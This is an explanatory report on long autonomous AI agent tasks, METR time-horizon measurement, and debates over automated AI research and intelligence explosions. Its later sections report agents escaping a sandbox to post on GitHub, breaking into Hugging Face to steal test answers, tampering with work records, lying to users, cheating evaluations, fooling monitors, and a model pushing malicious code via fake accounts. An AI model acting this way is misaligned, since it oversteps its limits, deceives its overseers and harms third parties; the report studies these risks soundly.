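# How AI researchers judge and respond to AI agents that complete long tasks on their own

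## What a multi-hour autonomous task is and how researchers measure it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It takes an action, such as editing a file or starting a program, receives the result and acts again, without a person intervening. In early 2023 the best model could complete software tasks that take a human programmer about four minutes. By November 2026 the best agents completed tasks that take a human expert about a working week. Some AI researchers treat this as progress to pursue, some as a danger that grows with each new model, and others think that people conclude more from the results than the tests can support. Nearly all of them base their arguments on the same set of measurements.

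Those measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents to find out whether their developers might lose control of them. METR rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured as the working time a human expert needs for them. This rating is called the agent's time horizon. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) calls METR's plot of time horizons the most famous chart in AI.

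### What makes a task long

METR looks for coherent units of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a large amount of work isn't necessarily a long task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current time-horizon values, gives the example of 1,000 math problems that take an hour each. METR counts these as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each work on one problem without talking to the others. The same rule applies to searching a ten-million-word text for scattered facts. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

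Agents have also tended to fail when each step depends on the earlier ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that introduced the time horizon, observes that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step. For example, if an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a ten-step task in 90% of attempts but a hundred-step task in only 37%. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so this calculation underestimates their success rate, but it shows why length by itself makes a task harder.

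The larger a task is, the less it differs from a collection of short ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, compares tasks of different sizes. Nobody could usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people. A day's task, such as writing a simple browser game, can be split into components, but they keep affecting each other, so one person working alone is probably fastest. A month of work often benefits from a written plan and a division of labour, and work that would take one person years nearly always needs both.

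Cotra reasons that if big projects were only bundles of shorter tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with manager agents handing out the pieces. She thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a project gain a lot from an intuitive grasp of the whole, and dividing six months of work into pieces that can be done without that grasp might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed rating very large tasks by the calendar time a big team would need, but METR's published series is based on how long a person takes working alone.

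### From a set of tasks to a curve

METR starts with tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has self-contained instructions and a result that a program can score. The first set, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) describe in the paper behind the blog post, combined 66 new, shorter tasks with two existing collections, HCAST (software tasks) and RE-Bench (research problems in machine learning). The easiest tasks, such as a factual question about a programming language's syntax, take a person a few seconds. Lee cites two much longer tasks. In one, a programmer needs about eight hours to speed up a tool that tests trading methods, using custom code for graphics processors. In the other, it takes about 30 hours to fix the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot that has to follow curves quickly although its wheels slip.

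METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The human baseline for a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of two hours and eight hours average four. These contractors start each task without prior knowledge of the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would need less time. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

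To test the agent, METR's staff then connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages the loop. They adjust the setup on a small development set so that they don't mistake a faulty connection for a failure of the model. They then run the agent six separate times on every task in the main set, roughly 1,000 runs in all, and limit the time and the amount of text the model may process in each run.

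The scaffold and surrounding software make some difference to the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which describes a revised test, compares METR's old evaluation software with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On identical tasks, the time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 after the switch to Inspect, while the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Of the five models compared, only o3 and GPT-4o had average scores that differed between the two systems by more than chance would explain.

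Before computing any results, the staff look for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent gets a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. They flag suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several reviewers decide which ones to score again. The staff also check that the model had a large enough text budget. The whole evaluation usually takes one to two weeks or more.

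METR now has, for each task, a human time and a record of the agent's successes and failures. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones, with the logarithm of human time along the bottom:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P(t) is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human expert time t. The other two numbers, h and β, come from the fit. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which P(t) equals one half. TheVALUE of β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, with each doubling of task length dividing the odds of success by 2^β. The 80% horizon, the task length at which P(t) equals 0.8, is h / 4^(1/β).

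METR reports a confidence interval for each horizon. To calculate it, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its data (families of related tasks, individual tasks and runs), refits the curve each time, and measures how much the resulting horizons vary.

### A worked example

Two published points determine the whole curve. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) repeated METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the two times is 137 / 25, or about 5.5. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so 5.5^β must equal 4, and β is about 0.81.

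The curve gives a predicted success rate for tasks of any length. GPT-5 should complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and about 26% of eight-hour tasks, even though eight hours is well beyond its time horizon. Its predicted success rate falls to 20% at about twelve and a half hours. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the 20% point is as many doublings of task length above the 50% point as the 80% point is below it.

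Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a flatter curve. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours and its 80% horizon is just over one hour, which puts β near 0.6. The formula predicts success on roughly 30% of 48-hour tasks. This extrapolates beyond the data, because the hardest tasks in METR's set took people about 30 hours.

In the March 2025 data, Bloom and colleagues found that 80% horizons followed a similar trend to 50% horizons but were roughly five times shorter. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about ten times shorter. The 50% horizon is useful for judging whether an agent can ever complete a day's work, but the 80% horizon is a better guide for someone who plans to rely on the agent's work, though even then the agent fails about one in five tasks of that length.

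For many jobs, one failure in five is still far too many, so a 99% horizon would be useful. METR does not publish one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could change the result substantially. Taken at face value, the GPT-5 curve reaches 99% at tasks of about half a minute.

### What the figure does not mean

The time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take humans, but people most often misread it as how long an agent can work by itself. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon does not run for 12 hours. METR does not report how long agents take because that depends heavily on who hosts the model and on the exact set-up.

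A 50% horizon describes an agent's success across tasks of that length, and its chance of completing any particular one can be much higher or lower. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third in every run, failed another third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from which task the agent gets, and retrying a failed task will often not help.

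The figure also depends on the kind of task. METR has found similar exponential growth in other domains, though at quite different absolute levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. "A 12-hour horizon" means 12 hours of self-contained, automatically scored, mostly software work. Researchers disagree about whether the method measures even that correctly.

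### The published series

Bloom and colleagues reported the first results in March 2025. The best models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table shows 50% horizons from GPT-2 onward. The values for GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and o1 are rounded figures from Lee, the value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra, and the rest come from METR's January 2026 revision.

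| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
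| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's time horizon is 3 hours 34 minutes here but 2 hours 17 minutes in the worked example because the tasks are different. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could cheat too easily. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

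Scores mostly rose for recent models and fell for old ones. GPT-5 gained 55%, while two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57%. This made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributed the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty among the new tasks. Part of the apparent speed-up between the two versions therefore came from the test, so anyone comparing two horizons should check that they come from the same version.

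### When the tasks run out

The wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is a sign of saturation, which occurs when the best models pass nearly every task in a test, so the test can no longer rank them. On an ordinary benchmark, the scores cluster below a ceiling. Lee's example is MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Since 2024, all the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%, which is about the highest score possible because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

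A time horizon has no such ceiling, but when a model begins to pass the hardest tasks, METR has fewer failures to show where the model's ability ends, and the upper end of the confidence interval rises sharply. That upper end was 2.3 times the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 and more than five times for Opus 4.6. Cotra reports that the set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to eight hours or to 20. METR's current estimate is about 12 hours, after it corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026.

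METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its web page and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. A month later METR (2026) tested the next model in that line, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Claude Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities from these results. METR judged the model roughly on trend and likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that span several weeks. That judgement relied partly on background information and on additional evidence from Anthropic.

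The remedy is to use longer tasks, but these are expensive. METR pays its contractors at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. He doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to try, since many would have to leave their jobs.

METR published a new set of tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on how well public models do the kinds of work that go into developing AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. The newest figures come from press reports. *AI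 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a human working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Both news reports give four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart. The March 2025 paper gave seven months, and four months is close to the later figure for models released since 2023. Small differences in doubling time add up quickly, as the last column shows.

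| Task set | Models in the trend | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2019, with older values before 2023 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
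| November 2026 | recent leading models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The November doubling time is longer than the 89 days that METR had calculated in January for models since 2024, and about half the one it first published. A 40-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 130 hours of human work if it doubled every seven months, and to about 400 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months.

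## The view that long autonomous work is progress to be pursued

Companies that build AI agents want time horizons to keep growing because most paid work comes in pieces longer than a few minutes. A programmer who can delegate only ten-minute tasks still has to divide the project, check each piece and fit the results together. An agent that can handle a week-long project removes much of that work, so one programmer can run several projects at once.

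Cognition supports this view with results from customers of Devin, the coding agent it sells. According to Cognition's *More Devins in More Places*, Mercedes-Benz cut a project to modernise old software from eight months to eight days, and the bank Itaú uses Devin to fix 70% of security vulnerabilities automatically. These figures come from the seller, and eight calendar days could still include a lot of work by engineers.

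Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduces a harder coding test, describes agentic software engineering as "far from solved". Models struggle to work out what users want, respect unwritten constraints and foresee the long-term effects of their changes, so people still have to step in. The test grades code on whether it is good enough to merge into a real project, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition still says that recent AI has made engineers "dramatically more productive".

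### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI applies the same reasoning to its own research. In a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that he described these goals as the main focus of OpenAI's research. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, envisions "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that work indefinitely and coherently, as people do.

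On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met its first goal of building a research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

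OpenAI expects automated research to lower the cost of advanced intelligence, so that people worldwide can benefit. It also expects help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." Capable, aligned systems could protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. But OpenAI writes that these reasons do not make rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace, "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It adds that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

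Some figures support the claim that agents multiply scarce researchers. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, and several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with their experiments saw attendance fall. One of those teams stopped its sessions to work on other system improvements.

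Hours of running time are a poor way to count researchers, though. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many people they could replace. An hour of agent work can be worth more than a human hour because agents work faster, or worth nothing if the attempt fails. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) answers "no", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. In OpenAI's own data, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than the few days of work in the definition of an intern.

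OpenAI concedes most of this. It says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as the usage figures. It makes the weaker claim that agents meaningfully accelerate research, and the interventions are compatible with an intern who works "under human direction".

Supporters also hope that science and medicine will benefit early. Pachocki has described automating scientific discovery as one of OpenAI's main priorities. But in work from March to June 2026, METR found that agents complete software projects of days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, such as rebuilding programs, finding security flaws or making code faster. This suggests that computing and mathematics will benefit well before medicine, where researchers must wait for patient trials to learn whether a drug works. OpenAI's plan allows for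 this order, since the company intends to automate AI research first and expects the resulting models to "directly enhance human welfare".

### Rebuilding programs without their source code

The best-documented long tasks come from *MirrorCode*, a test that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR. The agent has to recreate an entire program without seeing its code or using the internet. It has the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program with any input and observe the output. Because the agent can't translate the original line by line, it has to devise the whole program's structure itself.

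To pass, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent can check its code against the visible tests any number of times, but Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests, so a table of memorised answers would fail. Scoring happens on a separate system that does not contain the original program, so the new program cannot just call the original. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current setup.

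One of the 25 programs is gotree, a biology toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks to rebuild it. By that estimate, the human work would cost between $4,000 and $34,000 at $50 an hour, METR's minimum pay for contractors. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best rebuilt versions failed one of 2,001 tests, an unusual case in a command for editing dates, so the task remains unsolved under the strict rule.

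On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. But working for a long time does not guarantee success. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had an overall solve rate of 56% and GPT-5.5 had 44%, and that every model failed all the tasks in the largest category.

The paper on the test sounds more favourable in the passages that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 466*. Agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once and came within 1% on four more. The paper also counts Opus 4.7's version of pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language, as a success. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that the paper's text counts some near-perfect versions as successes, as Epoch AI does with gotree, while the solve rates require a perfect score.

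Before the agent started, people chose the program, assembled the tests and built the environment. The original program also served as an exact specification. Most software projects have no such specification, because the client is still working out what to build. Supporters can reply that the agent still had to learn how an unfamiliar system worked on its own. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this ability to "self-orient" is probably more important than the gain in coding skill.

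The models may also have seen these programs before, since all of them are open source. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed to rebuild some that did. It concludes that memorisation may have helped but was not the main factor in the results.

### Factoring records and research problems

In September 2026 two people used AI agents to break a record in factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a known large number. RSA encryption, which protects much internet traffic, depends on factoring being impractical for very large numbers. Factoring is an ideal checkable task because anyone can check an answer by multiplying the primes.

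The previous record, set in 2020, was the factoring of RSA-250, a 250-digit number. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier on Security, 2020) puts the computation at roughly 2,700 core-years, or one processor core running for 2,700 years, spread over tens of thousands of machines and a few months. Eric Lu of Cognition then factored RSA-260. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 270-digit RSA-896 sixteen days later, using Claude and idle graphics processors. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on these processors.

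It is much less clear here than in MirrorCode how much the agents did alone. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two primes and wrote that he had factored the number "with Claude", but didn't say how much each contributed. Scientific American reported that Lu's result seemingly involved no AI, but noted conflicting reports from Devin itself. In *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, by contrast, kjfriedo credits AI agents with helping. Much of the effort in these records is also raw computation, which would take just as long if a person had written the code. The records are good evidence that agents can speed up specialised engineering, but they don't establish a time horizon.

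In November, Google DeepMind's agents worked with cryptographers on 1024-bit RSA keys, an older standard. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that they cut the cost of forging signatures and found a cheaper way to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

Scientific American described Lu's record as an exception to a run of AI-powered results in mathematics. An unreleased OpenAI model contributed to that run by solving problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI says the model can keep working towards an objective over a long period through repeated attempts, which is useful in mathematics because most attempts at a hard proof fail.

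According to Clark, OpenAI also gave the same model a research task, the NanoGPT challenge, which is a public contest to train a small language model faster. The model devised a new schedule for reducing the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, and the result improved significantly. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest rules were to post results on GitHub, a public site, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the software barrier around it, and posted them on GitHub.

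### Change in small steps

People who favour longer autonomy argue that developers learn how to make agents safe through incidents like this one. In their view, if capability grows step by step, people notice faults while they are still small and control the next system better. OpenAI plans to proceed in steps like this, building an AI intern first and an AI researcher 18 months later, with people deciding at each stage whether to scale, pause or deploy.

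Many researchers expect AI to take over AI research gradually, at least at first. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen of them described a progression in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of research alone and finally runs whole research cycles.

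OpenAI has already made some corrections. After the GitHub incident, it paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that reviews an agent's whole run for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. They had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI shut down its training service and restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy.

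In both cases, though, the correction came after the agents had acted outside their limits, and longer runs make such acts harder to spot. Clark compares ten actions of 100 bits each, which give an overseer 1,000 bits to inspect, with 1,000 actions of 10,000 bits each, which give ten million. The interviews also support the gradualist argument less than the number 17 suggests, because the interviewees' predictions diverged for the period after AI becomes an autonomous developer. One scientist at a frontier lab compared that point to an event horizon, beyond which he could not see. Slow progress up to that point is little evidence of how fast progress will be afterwards.

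OpenAI accepts that safety work may not keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. It commits to slowing or stopping when it can't safeguard a system, and it calls for laws that would require companies to track their progress publicly. Some outside evidence suggests that oversight can work for now. METR found that the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning is likely to catch problems. A METR researcher playing the part of an AI agent inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

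A pause may also slow research less than it appears to. In August OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model, and over the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class training work fell by 59.2%. Growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A company that loses less research by restricting a dangerous model may do so more readily, but the restriction will also give safety research less extra time than people expect.

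### Wide release

The promise that cheap intelligence will benefit people everywhere depends on companies releasing their best agents. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. In ten interviews, researchers pointed out that computing power used to serve customers is unavailable for research. One said that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries.

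The sample was small and partly self-selected, since only some of the 182 people invited took part. Some interviewees also gave reasons for labs not to hold back models. Labs need revenue and new investment, and they may lose customers to competitors that release their models. One interviewee, a startup founder, thought people overrate the chance of secrecy because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

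GPT-6 Astra's history fits the founder's view. OpenAI restricted the model in August, and by 27 October Cognition had tested it and published its score alongside those of competing models. Price is a separate obstacle. OpenAI's median researcher uses $600 a day, which comes to $150,000 over 250 working days, and few people outside a well-funded company could spend that much.

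## The view that long autonomous work is a growing danger

Researchers who see long autonomous work as a danger mostly accept the evidence that its supporters cite, and many of them hope for the same benefits. They worry about what happens once agents take over AI research and people stop following the work closely. Their argument has four steps:

1. As agents complete longer tasks, those tasks come to include AI research itself.
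2. Automating AI research speeds up progress in everything else AI can do, including dangerous things.
3. Oversight, law and physical defences adapt more slowly.
4. Agents that work unwatched can do more harm before anyone notices.

All four claims are at least partly empirical. Companies can measure how much research their agents do, and a growing record of incidents shows how agents behave when nobody is watching them. Nobody has yet seen automation speed up AI progress many times over, so that claim depends on economic models. The claim about oversight and law is a forecast of how institutions will cope. Unwatched agents could do harm even if AI research never accelerated, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen may still worry about long runs.

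### How automated research could feed on itself

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues argue for taking this feedback loop seriously. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

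They think AI companies may automate their own research before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because the companies have unmatched data on how they do it. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In one early experiment, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the tests and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Agents still have many weaknesses. For example, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

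Once AI systems match expert researchers, a company could run millions of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. In an earlier test, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count for a day's work is off by a factor of ten, while frontier labs now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than current ones, and it would be lower if they need many more tokens for each task.

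Even a workforce of that size would achieve little if good ideas became harder to find just as quickly. Chan and colleagues model this balance with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour adds to progress, allowing for duplicated effort. The exponent β, unrelated to the β in METR's curve, sets how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the software improves. If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

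Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data to estimate r for three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current rate, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be over ten times faster than now.

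That result is very sensitive to r. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range for r extends below 1. At 0.73, the bottom of one range, each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the last, and progress would fade. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. The estimate could also be too low, since most studies ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

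The equation also leaves out bottlenecks. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and if experiments must grow with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. A single training run can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They accept that productivity gains so far are too small to cause an explosion, but they think newer systems are getting close. Runaway acceleration is therefore the least certain part of the argument.

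### Why defences and law could fall behind

A smaller speed-up would still leave people less time to respond. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both faster, but a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Computer security is more balanced because attack and defence are both largely digital, although slow procedures in organisations can still delay defenders.

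Lawmakers may not know when to act, because companies use their strongest systems internally first. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting rules either do not adequately cover this internal research or do not specify what companies must report. People inside the companies who no longer do the research themselves lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its tests, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

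Chan and colleagues also worry that one actor could become too powerful to restrain, because courts, rival companies and other states can restrain it only while it can't vastly outthink them. A state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might threaten or attack it first to prevent that.

Chan and colleagues argue that the stakes justify preparing even though society may have more time than this suggests. They concede that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, that new technologies would still need slow experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval, and that AI could also speed up safety research.

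### METR's investigation of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, has some of the most direct evidence on what agents do when people aren't watching. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies use them. It assessed what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether those attempts could succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

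METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges to assess what agents could do. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR also collected incidents from public reports, the companies and its own tests to judge whether agents would attempt harm. For the same purpose, it looked at the incentives that training creates, but it put little weight on artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour.

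METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary than at easily checked software work. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Its findings cover models from early 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger ones since.

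The incidents show agents overreaching and deceiving people. METR rated each one by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and what it did to avoid detection. Some agents broke out of sandboxes or used resources they weren't meant to have, and others lied to users or erased evidence. In some runs on long tasks that looked successful, the agent had cheated, for example by hacking the evaluation. METR found that agents routinely did such things to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

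An agent that cheats to pass a test is less alarming than one with plans of its own, because it is still trying to do what it was asked to do, or at least to look as if it has. But cheating does more damage as tasks get longer. If an agent fakes a result on the first day of a two-week project and nobody checks it, all the later work may depend on that result.

### Incidents that reached real people

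In several cases in 2026, the overreach went beyond the developers' computers. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests separately. Chan and colleagues say the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their work.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

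Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth case from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August while gathering transcripts for METR. That break-in went unnoticed for seven months, which supports the claim that people may learn of harm late. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Such incidents therefore seem rare, though many agents in those transcripts may have lacked the internet connection needed to cause one.

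The most troubling case happened in July, when AISI staff gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without its usual security safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), it tried to slip malicious code into someone else's software and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

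In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to test whether the model had taken everything for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Confusion therefore can't fully explain the behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

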